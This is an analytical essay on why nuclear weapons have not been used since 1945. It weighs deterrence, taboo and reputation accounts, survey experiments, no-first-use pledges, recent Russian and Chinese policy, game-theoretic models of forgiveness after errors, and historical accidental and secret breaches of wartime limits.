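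In public, Eisenhower kept describing the weapons as ordinary. On 16 March 1955, during a crisis over islands that the Chinese Nationalists held, he said he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. (The date comes from *Use of Atom Weapons*, a newspaper report from that April. Schelling's lecture gives it as 12 March.) Time reported that at another press conference he called the smaller weapons "an almost routine part of our equipment".

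Small nuclear weapons also became more and more available. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* records American officials' plans to tell NATO allies about a "family of weapons" with yields from fairly small to very large. A memorandum at the National Security Archive records a later debate about sending atomic-capable weapons to South Korea, where the armistice restricted new arms. By the early 1960s American soldiers had the Davy Crockett, a launcher small enough to mount on a jeep. Its warhead yielded the equivalent of 10 or 20 tons of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tons at Hiroshima.

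Official attitudes changed under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Their defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed NATO to build up conventional forces so that it would depend less on nuclear ones. In September 1964 Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and that for "19 peril-filled years" no nation had used the atom against another. Schelling was struck by this way of counting, which made each year without use part of the argument against use.

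### Why the limit fell at "none"

Small nuclear weapons seemed to make other limits possible. Governments could have tolerated yields below one kiloton, use only at sea, or use only against troops who had crossed a border. Schelling thought Dulles probably saw the island crisis of 1955 as an excellent opportunity to set such a precedent, since the targets would have been invasion forces on beaches or at sea, with no civilians nearby.

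Schelling had explained in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* why such lines were unlikely to work. He asked readers to imagine each writing down a limit on nuclear weapons, without consulting anyone, and winning a prize only if they all wrote the same one. The limit could cover the weapons' size, number, targets or users, or anything else. He predicted, without running the experiment, that people who chose a simple, all-or-nothing limit would find others who had written the same one, while people who chose anything more elaborate would find few or none.

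Progress in weapons design strengthened his argument. If nuclear weapons had come in only two sizes, "no large ones" might have served as a limit. Once designers could produce almost any yield, no particular yield stood out as a limit. The same was true of delivery methods and targets. People who wanted small weapons to make nuclear use more acceptable were therefore also removing the natural points at which that use might have stopped.

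The limit on nuclear use rested on what each side expected of the other, so Schelling thought governments could strengthen or weaken it by how they talked and acted in peacetime. In his view, using nuclear explosives to move earth would weaken it, while even discussing a test ban would strengthen it. Opponents of the neutron bomb had a similar worry in the 1970s. The weapon would have killed mainly by radiation, with less damage from blast and heat, and they feared commanders would be tempted to use it because it seemed milder.

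He also expected the first use of nuclear weapons to discredit the limit, perhaps permanently. A government that used them over a small island should therefore care more about the precedent than about the island. By 2005 he was less sure that first use would discredit the limit. He thought the horror of a new attack might have renewed the revulsion, or the weapons might have proved useful and become normal.

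The theory explains why the limit was no use at all, but it doesn't prove that a more permissive limit would have failed, since no two enemies have tried one. The restraint on use survived more than 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so it didn't depend on keeping every nuclear explosion out of sight.

### Deterrence, taboo or reputation?

Deterrence is the simplest explanation. Once two enemies can each destroy the other's cities even after being struck first, starting a nuclear war is close to suicide. This explains the restraint between Washington and Moscow well from about the late 1950s, but it works less well for the years before 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and for later wars between nuclear-armed states and countries without nuclear weapons.

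The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons developed alongside deterrence. In her account, it restrains leaders through public opinion at home, opinion abroad, and their own belief that a civilised state does not use such weapons. Her best evidence is records of American officials rejecting nuclear use, or refusing to consider it, in wars where it might have helped.

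In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul prefers "tradition" to "taboo," which he considers too strong because governments keep plans for nuclear use, threaten it, and in most cases refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first. He argues that leaders hold back because the effects would be terrible and because the user would damage its reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. He also draws evidence from the behavior of weaker states. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Their leaders must have been fairly confident that their opponents would not respond with nuclear weapons.

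The two accounts overlap, but they predict different things about what leaders say in private. Leaders bound by Tannenwald's taboo should find nuclear use close to unthinkable, while those restrained by reputation, as Paul argues, should consider it, weigh the consequences and decide against it. The minutes of 1953 fit Paul's account better. The Soviet war in Afghanistan seems to fit Tannenwald's better, since Schelling never came across any public discussion of a nuclear option there. But the Soviet government did not debate its war plans in public, so the lack of public discussion is weak evidence about what its leaders considered.

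### Enemies who could not reply in kind

Apart from the confrontation between the superpowers, every case of non-use in Schelling's lecture involved an opponent without nuclear weapons, but these cases differ more than that shared feature suggests.

The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, though its officials considered using them. In 1967 a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia and advised against it, partly because the enemy offered few good targets. They also warned that American bases would be very vulnerable if the Soviet Union or China gave the enemy similar weapons. In February 1968 General William Westmoreland began planning for the use of nuclear weapons in case the base at Khe Sanh was about to fall, but President Johnson had the planning stopped. In April 1972 President Nixon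 told his adviser Henry Kissinger in a taped conversation that he would rather use the nuclear bomb, and Kissinger replied that this would be "too much". North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but its allies China and the Soviet Union did, so deterrence was never entirely absent.

Iraq in 1991 is a better test, because it had no nuclear-armed ally likely to fight for it. President Bush warned Iraq not to use its chemical weapons, and many people took this as a nuclear threat. His secretary of state, James Baker, wrote in his memoirs that Bush had already decided privately not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons. General Colin Powell, the senior American officer, had asked his staff what a nuclear attack on Iraqi troops would involve. He later wrote that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread out in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

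Schelling thought that if Iraq had used gas with devastating effect and the president had felt compelled to escalate, the armed forces would have chosen nuclear weapons over gas, because they had trained with nuclear weapons and traditionally despised poison. Baker's account suggests that Bush would not have used nuclear weapons. But the American army was winning easily, so it lost almost nothing by not using them.

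The main weakness in all this evidence is that no nuclear-armed government has yet had to choose between using the bomb and being destroyed. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan lost wars they could survive losing. Britain won in the Falklands without needing the bomb. Israel came closest to an emergency in 1973, when Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal, but it recovered within days.

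Even so, Italy and Japan used gas against enemies who could not reply with it, although they were in no danger of destruction either. No government has used nuclear weapons against a country without them since 1945. The comparison isn't exact, because far more governments have had access to gas and an order to use it was easier to hide. But it is still the best reason to think that something besides fear of a reply in kind has protected countries without the bomb.

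### What the survey experiments measured

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether ordinary Americans shared the taboo. They gave a national sample a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria, and asked whether the United States should destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. Both strikes would kill the same number of Syrian civilians, so respondents could not choose between them on that basis. The nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success in every version of the story, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version.

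When the two strikes were equally likely to succeed, 19 per cent preferred the nuclear one. If people had been indifferent between the weapons, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, so most felt some aversion. When the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance of success, 51 per cent preferred the nuclear one. So for about a third of the public, better odds outweighed the aversion. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear the precedent, which fits Paul's account better than Tannenwald's.

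Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They described a war in which Iran had attacked an American ship and an American invasion of Iran had stalled. The president could order the army on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad.

| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Respondents who preferred it to the ground war |
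|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

Support fell by only 8 percentage points when the number of civilian deaths was multiplied by twenty, and rose by 11 when conventional bombs replaced the nuclear one. The aversion to nuclear weapons and the concern for foreign civilians were both real but modest. About six in ten people said they would approve of either nuclear attack if the president ordered it.

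Later studies have partly changed this picture. In *Still Taboo?* (2021), Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells repeated the Syrian design and found that people became less willing to use nuclear weapons when the story described the effects more vividly. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the conventional bombing question about Iran and found that most Americans believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that their answers depend heavily on whether the survey mentions law and ethics. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, extended the research to Britain, France and Israel and found willingness to use nuclear weapons there too.

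These experiments are good evidence that public opinion would not reliably stop an American president who wanted to use the bomb, but much weaker evidence about what a president would want. Respondents had a few minutes to consider a story in which the results of each choice were largely known. A president would hear from advisers who disagreed, and would have to deal with allies and live with the consequences. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly looked at records of war games that American officials and strategists had played during the Cold War. The players were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the surveys of the public would suggest. War games have a similar weakness, since the players don't face the real consequences of their decisions.

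A taboo could also work through opinion in allied countries, which these surveys of Americans can't measure. In 1953, for example, Eisenhower worried about opinion in Britain and France.

### Promising not to go first

With a no-first-use pledge, a government publicly commits to part of this restraint. It promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but keeps its weapons and its right to retaliate with them.

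On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances". The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in June 1982, and Russia dropped it in November 1993. India announced a more conditional pledge in 2003. It would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, but it kept the option of a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack. In 2019 its defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said the policy's future would depend on circumstances.

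The United States has always refused to make a no-first-use pledge. During the Cold War, NATO expected to be outnumbered in Europe and relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing. In 1982 four former officials, including Robert McNamara, called for a no-first-use policy, which they thought would require stronger conventional forces. The Obama administration considered a pledge and decided against it. In 2022 the Biden administration concluded that a pledge would be unacceptably risky, given the non-nuclear weapons that rivals were developing.

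Countries mostly seem to pledge no first use when they give up little by doing so. The Soviet Union made the pledge while its army was the stronger one in Europe, and Russia withdrew it when that army was in decline. India, which has stronger conventional forces than Pakistan, has made a pledge, while Pakistan refuses to. China was weaker than both superpowers when it made its pledge in 1964, but it had so few bombs that a first strike on either of them would have been suicidal.

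Supporters say a no-first-use pledge makes a crisis less dangerous. A government that fears a nuclear attack at any moment may be tempted to fire first, and a rival's believable pledge reduces that temptation. Opponents say it would encourage conventional attacks, and that allies such as Japan and South Korea might build their own bombs if they lost confidence in American protection. Much of this dispute is about who would believe the pledge. If nobody did, it would bring neither the benefit nor the harm. The worst result for the United States would be if only its allies believed it, because they might lose confidence in American protection while its enemies remained just as tempted to fire first.

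### What would make the promise believable?

A no-first-use pledge alone should change a rival's mind very little. Inspectors cannot verify intentions, and a government that planned to strike first would have every reason to promise that it wouldn't.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a government's restraint is sincere. Let s be the probability that an insincere government would behave in the same way as a sincere one. After seeing the behaviour, the rival should put the chance of sincerity at

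0.5/(0.5 + 0.5s) = 1/(1 + s).

A promise, such as a no-first-use pledge, becomes more believable when a government also does things that would get in its way if it meant to break it. If, to use invented numbers, we start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a government is sincere, the pledge alone leaves that figure almost unchanged, because an insincere government would be about as likely to make it. If the government also does something that a sincere government would always do, but an insincere one would do only a quarter of the time, the chance that it is sincere rises to 80 per cent.

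Storing warheads apart from missiles is the best-known example. China did this for decades with most of its arsenal, and India has done it with much of its own. A country that has to take warheads out of storage, move them and fit them to missiles would find it hard to launch a surprise attack. It also risks being attacked before its weapons are ready. Accepting that risk is evidence that a government doesn't plan to strike first, since one that did would be unlikely to accept the delay.

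Spending on conventional forces can also be evidence that a government thinks a war could stay non-nuclear. In the 1960s the Soviet Union denied that this was possible in Europe, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop ordinary bombs there. Schelling points out that these would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. He considered the conventional build-up on both sides one of the most important arms control understandings of the Cold War, although neither government acknowledged it. The Soviet no-first-use pledge of 1982 was explicit but persuaded few people in the West. East German records that came to light after 1990 confirmed some of these doubts by showing that the Warsaw Pact had held exercises that practised early and heavy use of nuclear weapons.

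Posture is also limited evidence of a government's intentions. Outsiders learn how warheads are stored mainly from satellites and spying. A government can change its posture within days, and a rival that sees warheads moving towards missiles in a crisis can't tell whether the government plans to strike first or is preparing to retaliate.

### Russia's threats since 2022

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and no treaty that obliges a nuclear-armed state to fight for it. When President Putin announced the invasion in February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered his nuclear forces to raise their readiness. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) describes the pushback as immediate and almost universal. The UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to deplore the order. Russian officials then denied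 any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began citing the conditions for their use in Russia's published doctrine.

In November 2024 Russia widened its conditions for using nuclear weapons. The new doctrine allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatens the territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, or to information that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones are crossing the Russian border. These details come from the Ukrainian site Vlasti.net, which summarized an Institute for the Study of War report. When the doctrine changed, Ukrainian troops had already seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and Ukraine has continued its long-range strikes on Russian territory since.

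On 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article in a Moscow law journal. He wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered the possibility of a nuclear strike (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he also wrote that Russia had never decided to use nuclear weapons in the war because there had been no need. He said that a secret transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine could be grounds for a pre-emptive strike.

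By Medvedev's own account, Ukraine and its allies have crossed Russia's declared lines without a nuclear response, while the older line against any nuclear use has held. That makes the declared lines harder to believe, but it doesn't show which explanation of non-use is right, because several could apply. Russia had reason to fear a strong American reaction and the disapproval of China and India, and its army was usually not losing badly enough to need nuclear weapons. The threats may still have made Western governments slower to send some weapons.

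### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads but never restricted their use, so its end did not remove any promise against striking first. It had also provided for inspections and data exchanges, which helped each side judge the other's preparations, but these had stopped before the treaty expired.

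*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant wrote that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China refuses to join such talks. According to Xinhua, its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee in October 2026 that the demand was unfair and that China's forces were far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

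The period after the treaty will also test Schelling's view that tacit limits on quantity do not last. If both sides stay close to 1,550 warheads for years without any agreement, that would be only weak evidence against his view, because the treaty made that number conspicuous.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, The Korea Times, 2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Reagan and Gorbachev made the same vow in 1985. The declaration is not a no-first-use pledge, and none of the three leaders gave up any option by signing it.

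### China's promise and its newer missiles

China has kept the wording of its pledge. Li said in October 2026 that the policy had not changed and would not, and he described the promise itself as the most practical form of transparency. In another speech to the same committee, which Xinhua also reported, he called on nuclear-armed states to negotiate a treaty on mutual no first use.

The forces behind China's no-first-use pledge have changed a great deal. China had a few hundred warheads in 2020. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) suggested in 2024 that China might be keeping a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime, and in 2025 it estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in total. China has built about 350 new missile silos, and American officials believe it has loaded more than 100 of them. After SIPRI reported further growth in June 2026, a Chinese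 defence ministry spokesman replied that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and still follows a no-first-use policy (China Military Online, *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable*, 2026).

None of this breaks the no-first-use pledge. A government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack has good reason to want more and to keep some ready. But a small arsenal with warheads in storage would have made a first strike very difficult, and the new arrangement makes one less difficult. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception, more than deliberate design, increasingly shape the nuclear relationship between China and the United States.

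American officials also believe that China is preparing to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before the first warheads land. Chinese leaders could regard that as retaliation, consistent with their no-first-use pledge. If the warning were false, the launch would be the first use of nuclear weapons since 1945.

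## What happens when a line is crossed by accident or in secret?

Lost crews, faulty equipment and careless officers have caused many breaches that their side's leaders did not intend. A missile launch on a false warning would be an extreme case. Reciprocity makes such accidents dangerous because a government has to answer breaches to deter them, but often can't tell at first whether a breach was deliberate.

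### How one mistake becomes a feud

In the repeated game described earlier, each side kept a limit until the other broke it, and then never kept it again. Under that rule, a single accident would end the limit for good. A milder rule, tit for tat, is to start with restraint and then copy whatever the other side did in the previous round. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which the players' moves always came through correctly. Governments usually respond to each other in a similar way.

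Suppose both sides follow tit for tat and one bombs the wrong town. In the next round, the victim retaliates while the side at fault copies the victim's earlier restraint. They then swap roles each round, with each side only answering the other's latest breach. According to lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011), this cycle continues at least until one side makes another mistake.

The damage can be calculated with the payoffs used before: 3 each if both sides keep the limit, 1 each if both break it, and, if only one breaks it, 5 for that side and 0 for the other. Suppose each side has a small chance, e, of making an error in any round. While both keep the limit, the chance that an error by either side starts a feud is about 2e per round. In each round of a feud, one side is due to retaliate and the other to hold back. There is a chance of about e that the first holds back by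 mistake, which restores peace, and about the same chance that the second attacks by mistake, after which both keep breaking the limit. Once both are breaking it, the chance that either side holds back by accident, which returns them to the alternating feud, is again about 2e per round.

Over a long game, the sides must leave each condition as often as they enter it. They therefore spend a quarter of the time at peace, half of it in alternating feuds and a quarter breaking the limit together. An alternating feud pays each side 5 and 0 by turns, or 2.5 on average, so the overall average is

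¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two players who follow tit for tat but sometimes err do no better in the long run than two who toss coins. This holds however rare the errors are, because rarer errors start fewer feuds but also take longer to end them. If each side errs once in 100 rounds, a peace lasts about 50 rounds on average, and so does a feud in which the sides take turns retaliating. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of error. Making accidents rarer is therefore not enough if the rule for answering them stays the same.

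### How much forgiveness is safe?

Molander's remedy is to leave some breaches unanswered. Let q be the share that a side forgives, and consider a rival that is tempted to break the limit once and then go back to keeping it. The breach brings the rival 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the victim retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the rival then gets 0 instead of 3. The breach does not pay as long as

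2 ≤ 3(1 − q), which means that q can be at most 1/3.

A rival that broke the limit in every round would get 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q, which is no better than 3 if q is at most 1/2. The condition for a single breach is stricter, so with these payoffs a side can safely forgive up to one breach in three.

If both sides do this, an error leads to a first retaliation with probability 2/3, a second with probability 4/9, a third with probability 8/27, and so on. These probabilities add up to 2, so one error leads to two retaliations on average. Both sides then return to observing the limit without needing a lucky mistake. About one error in eight would still lead to five or more retaliations.

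The safe rate of forgiveness shrinks as competitive pressure grows. If a lone breach brought 6 instead of 5, the rival would gain 3 from it and could lose at most 3 afterwards, so no forgiveness would be safe. The safe rate also shrinks if the rival is impatient. The one-third figure assumes that the rival cares about the next round as much as this one. If the rival gives the next round a weight of 0.9, the safe rate falls to about a quarter, and to zero at a weight of two thirds.

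Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating prisoner's dilemma*, studied a version of the game in which players take turns, which is closer to how governments respond to each other. The most successful strategy retaliated once and then tried restraint again, even if the other player had not stopped. This could hurt the player using it in the short term but helped in the long term.

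Real governments, however, forgive breaches that look accidental rather than breaches chosen at random, so a rival has a reason to disguise deliberate ones. If a good excuse raises the chance of forgiveness from a third to a half, a single breach still gains the rival 2 but now loses it only 1.5. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything there, and President Trump suggested that it could have been a mistake. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not. A single stray drone would have been much easier to excuse.

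The side at fault can also end a feud by accepting one retaliation without answering it. This does less damage than waiting for forgiveness and gives cheats less to exploit, since the side at fault bears the loss. But it works only if both sides know who made the mistake. Few governments would invite an attack on themselves, but they can make amends in other ways, such as apologising in public, compensating the victim or punishing their own officers.

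### Five accidents

Fritz-Julius Lemp, captain of the German submarine *U-30*, sank the liner *Athenia* on 3 September 1939, a few hours after Britain declared war. Of the more than 1,400 people on board, 117 died, including 28 Americans. Lemp later said he had mistaken the ship, which was darkened and zigzagging, for an armed merchant cruiser, which he was free to sink without warning. He kept radio silence, so his superiors did not know what he had done. Germany denied responsibility at once. Hitler then ordered his submarines not to attack any passenger ships. That order was the best evidence that he had not intended the attack, but Britain could not see it and concluded that unrestricted submarine warfare had begun.

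Lemp returned to port at the end of September and told Admiral Dönitz the truth. The navy swore the crew to secrecy and replaced the page in the submarine's log. In October the Nazi party's newspaper accused Churchill of sinking the ship. The real story came out only at the Nuremberg trials. An honest admission might not have saved the submarine rules, because the German naval staff already wanted to be rid of them. But after the false denial, Britain had no reason to treat the sinking as a mistake.

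The Allies risked a similar misunderstanding about gas. On 2 December 1943 about 100 German bombers attacked the port of Bari in southern Italy. They destroyed several ships, including the American *John Harvey*, which was secretly carrying some 2,000 mustard gas bombs so that the Allies could retaliate if Germany used gas first. The explosion killed the people on board who knew about the cargo, and the mustard mixed with the oil in which sailors were swimming. More than 600 servicemen went to hospital with gas injuries, and more than 80 of them died. Nobody reliably counted the civilian casualties.

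For several days the doctors did not know what they were treating. Lieutenant Colonel Stewart Alexander, a gas specialist from Eisenhower's headquarters, recognised the signs of mustard and had to consider whether German aircraft had dropped it. He plotted where the victims had been in the harbour, which pointed to the *John Harvey*, and a diver brought up pieces of an American bomb. Without that work, the Allies might have thought they had proof of a German gas attack. Germany might have taken the shipment as a sign that the Allies were about to use gas. The Allies tried to keep the disaster secret. When the American chiefs of staff admitted it in February 1944, they added that the United States would use gas only in retaliation. The limit needed no repair because neither side had used gas as a weapon, but Bari tested whether people could correctly tell if it had been broken.

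On 8 October 1950, as American troops were moving into North Korea, two American jets flew about 60 miles past the Soviet border and machine-gunned an airfield at Sukhaya Rechka, near Vladivostok. They made three passes over the field, where some twenty fighters were parked, and the Soviet defenders apparently did nothing. The next day the deputy foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, tried to hand a protest to Walworth Barbour, a senior American diplomat in Moscow. Barbour refused it, saying that the forces in the area belonged to the United Nations. The protest, printed in the Otago Daily Times' *Russian Note of Protest* (1950), demanded strict punishment and assurances for the future but did not threaten retaliation.

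American officials at first denied the attack. Barbour suspected that Moscow was collecting complaints for propaganda, but he still advised Washington to press its inquiry and publish the findings (Barbour (1950), *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Barbour) to the Secretary of State*). The United States published them on 19 October in a note to the Secretary-General (Spanish text in United Nations (1950), *Cablegrama del 18 de octubre de 1950, dirigido al Secretario General*). It blamed a navigation error and the pilots' failure to identify their target. The commander of the air group had lost his post, the two pilots faced disciplinary action, and the United States expressed public regret and offered to pay for the damage. This gave the Soviet government most of what it had demanded. It never took up the offer of money and let the matter drop.

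Eleven days was a long time to leave an attack on a nuclear-armed state unexplained, but the limit held, mainly because Stalin did not want an open war with the United States. Soviet pilots began fighting Americans over Korea a few weeks later, but their commander gave the UN advance towards the Chinese border as the reason.

Similar excuses may have worked less well with China, because each repeated incident made it harder to believe in a mistake. In August the American government conceded that one of its aircraft might have attacked a Chinese airstrip by mistake, and proposed a UN inquiry into the damage (*U.S. Admits Plane, By Mistake, May Have Strafed Chinese Airfield*). In October the Chinese foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, protested to the United Nations about further flights over Chinese villages, which he called deliberate reconnaissance and part of an effort to extend the war. By then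 China had stronger reasons to intervene, so these flights probably changed little.

On 9 March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, which, like India, had nuclear weapons. The missile carried no warhead. It flew through Pakistani airspace for more than three minutes and crashed near Mian Channu, nearly 80 miles inside the country, without killing anyone. Pakistan had tracked it on radar, and its armed forces publicly described its path the next day. India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, called it "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan protested that India had not warned it through their hotline, and demanded a joint investigation, which India refused. In August, India dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, which suggests that human error was at least partly responsible.

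Pakistan had good reason to wait. A single missile that didn't explode made little sense as an attack, and the two countries were at peace. In May 2025, when they were firing missiles at each other's air bases, the same mistake would have been much harder to recognise.

On 15 November 2022, during one of Russia's heaviest missile attacks on Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about four miles from the Ukrainian border. An early news report, citing an American official, said that Russian missiles had hit a member of NATO. Poland raised the readiness of some of its forces and called its allies together. Within hours, President Biden said that the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day, Poland and NATO concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had missed its target, and that nobody had attacked Poland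 on purpose. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, at first denied that the missile was Ukrainian. NATO had been tracking the airspace itself, so it did not have to rely on his word or Russia's.

### The secret air war over Korea

Soviet pilots in Korea crossed a line deliberately and in secret. From November 1950 until the armistice, they regularly fought American pilots, although neither government wanted an open war between the superpowers. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that the Soviet pilots wore Chinese uniforms, flew aircraft with Chinese markings and had orders to speak Korean on the radio. They were not allowed to fly over UN-held territory, because a crash there would have exposed them.

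Their commander described the operation in the Wilson Center's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953). At first the pilots' combat area ended at the Yalu and the coast. After Chinese and North Korean troops advanced, the pilots also covered North Korea to a depth of 75 kilometres. The force grew from about 60 combat-ready crews to between 120 and 150 after July 1951. It claimed to have shot down 1,097 aircraft and admitted losing 319 aircraft and 110 pilots. American records show far fewer losses than the force claimed, but the fighting was plainly on a large scale.

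The American government soon saw through the disguise, but it kept the secret too. By March 1951 the CIA had what it considered the first acceptable evidence of Soviet pilots in combat (CIA, 1951). An American analysis of radio traffic from spring 1952 found Soviet pilots in about 75 per cent of the MiG-15s in combat over North Korea and Chinese pilots in only 10 per cent (CIA, 1952).

The political scientist Austin Carson explains this in his book *Secret Wars* (2018). According to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, Winter-Levy's (2019) review of the book, Carson thinks both governments were trying to control two dangers. One was pressure from hawks at home. If Americans had learned that Russians were killing their airmen, many would have demanded the wider war that MacArthur wanted. The other was misunderstanding between the enemies. A government that hides its intervention signals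 that it cares about the outcome but wants the war to stay limited. Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), compares the hidden fighting to the backstage of a theatre, where actors can do things that would spoil the play if the audience saw them. He calls the mutual silence "tacit collusion".

A state's silence about a breach can also protect the rule it broke. According to Winter-Levy, the legal scholar Alexandra Perina argues that acts a state refuses to admit can't count as evidence of the state practice that customary law is based on. A government that hides a breach leaves the old rule in place instead of asking others to accept a new one, as it would by openly defending the breach.

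A clash near the Soviet coast supports Carson better than the fighting along the Yalu does, because the Soviet aircraft took off from Soviet territory. On 18 November 1952, while an American carrier force was attacking North Korean towns close to the border, MiGs met US Navy jets about 65 miles south of Vladivostok. A ground controller had directed the MiGs "to give battle", according to the CIA (1952). Four pilots died, and both governments denied the fight had taken place (Liebman, 2022, in *Panther vs. MiG*).

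Americans were also testing the limit at the Yalu. The Soviet corps commander complained that in 1953 American "hunters" became more active around the airfields at Andong, on the Chinese side of the river. So each side was secretly breaking a limit it claimed to keep, but the war still did not spread to open attacks on Chinese or Soviet cities.

Fear of escalation may not have been the only reason the United States stayed silent. The evidence came largely from intercepted radio messages, and publishing it would have warned the Soviet Union to protect its communications. Carson tests his explanation against 16 interventions in several wars and finds that it gets both the outcome and the reasoning right in 12. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020), the political scientist and reviewer John Schuessler sees a tension in the theory. If all the great powers think a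 wider war would be disastrous, it is not obvious why hawks would have so much influence or why enemies would misread each other so easily.

Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, points out that secrecy suits only limited missions. China needed a huge army to drive UN forces back in 1950 and could not have hidden it. Commercial satellites and smartphones now make even small missions harder to hide. Carson expects governments to rely more on open secrets, which are widely known but not officially admitted. An open secret might still spare leaders from having to respond, but it protects them less from a public that can see the evidence.

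### Why some accidents were survivable

The limits held after the accidents at Bari, Sukhaya Rechka, Mian Channu and Przewodów. Each was a single event, and investigators had reason to doubt that it was an attack. An explanation followed within days, neither side wanted a larger fight, and there was still a clear line to return to. The sinking of the *Athenia* and the bombs that fell on London in August 1940 differed in several of these respects.

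| Accident | Reason to doubt intent | Credible explanation | Wish to escalate | The limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bari, 1943 | Gas injuries centred on an Allied ship | Inside the Allied command, within days | None | No gas by either side |
| Soviet airfield, 1950 | Two aircraft, far from the fighting | After 11 days | None | No open attacks on Soviet territory |
| Mian Channu, 2022 | One missile, no explosion | After 2 days | None | Peace along the border |
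| Przewodów, 2022 | One missile, on a grain facility | After 1 day | None | No war between NATO and Russia |
| *Athenia*, 1939 | Hitler's orders, which Britain could not see | In 1946 | In the German navy | Largely gone by October |
| London, 1940 | Twelve aircraft, light damage | None from Germany | On both sides | Gone within two weeks |

The London raid began much like the accidents that did no lasting harm, as a single error that the other side had reason to suspect. But Germany did not explain the error, and Britain did not know that the crews had been punished. Britain also retaliated the next night, before an explanation could have arrived, whereas the Soviet Union had protested and waited.

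An apology might have changed little in 1940, when both bombing campaigns were already moving towards the capitals. The wish to escalate and the weakness of the line probably mattered more than the lack of an explanation, but six cases are too few to be sure, because the favourable conditions mostly occurred together. Saying that the line was "intact the next day" also partly describes the result. It can count as a cause only if it means that the limit was clear and both sides were keeping it before the accident.

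Evidence from a larger set of crises gives some support for a conciliatory first response. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, examined 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 and found that adversaries were more likely to respond in kind to both escalation and de-escalation when the stakes were low. But the study does not separate accidents from deliberate acts, and accidents that both governments quickly smoothed over may be missing because they never became crises.

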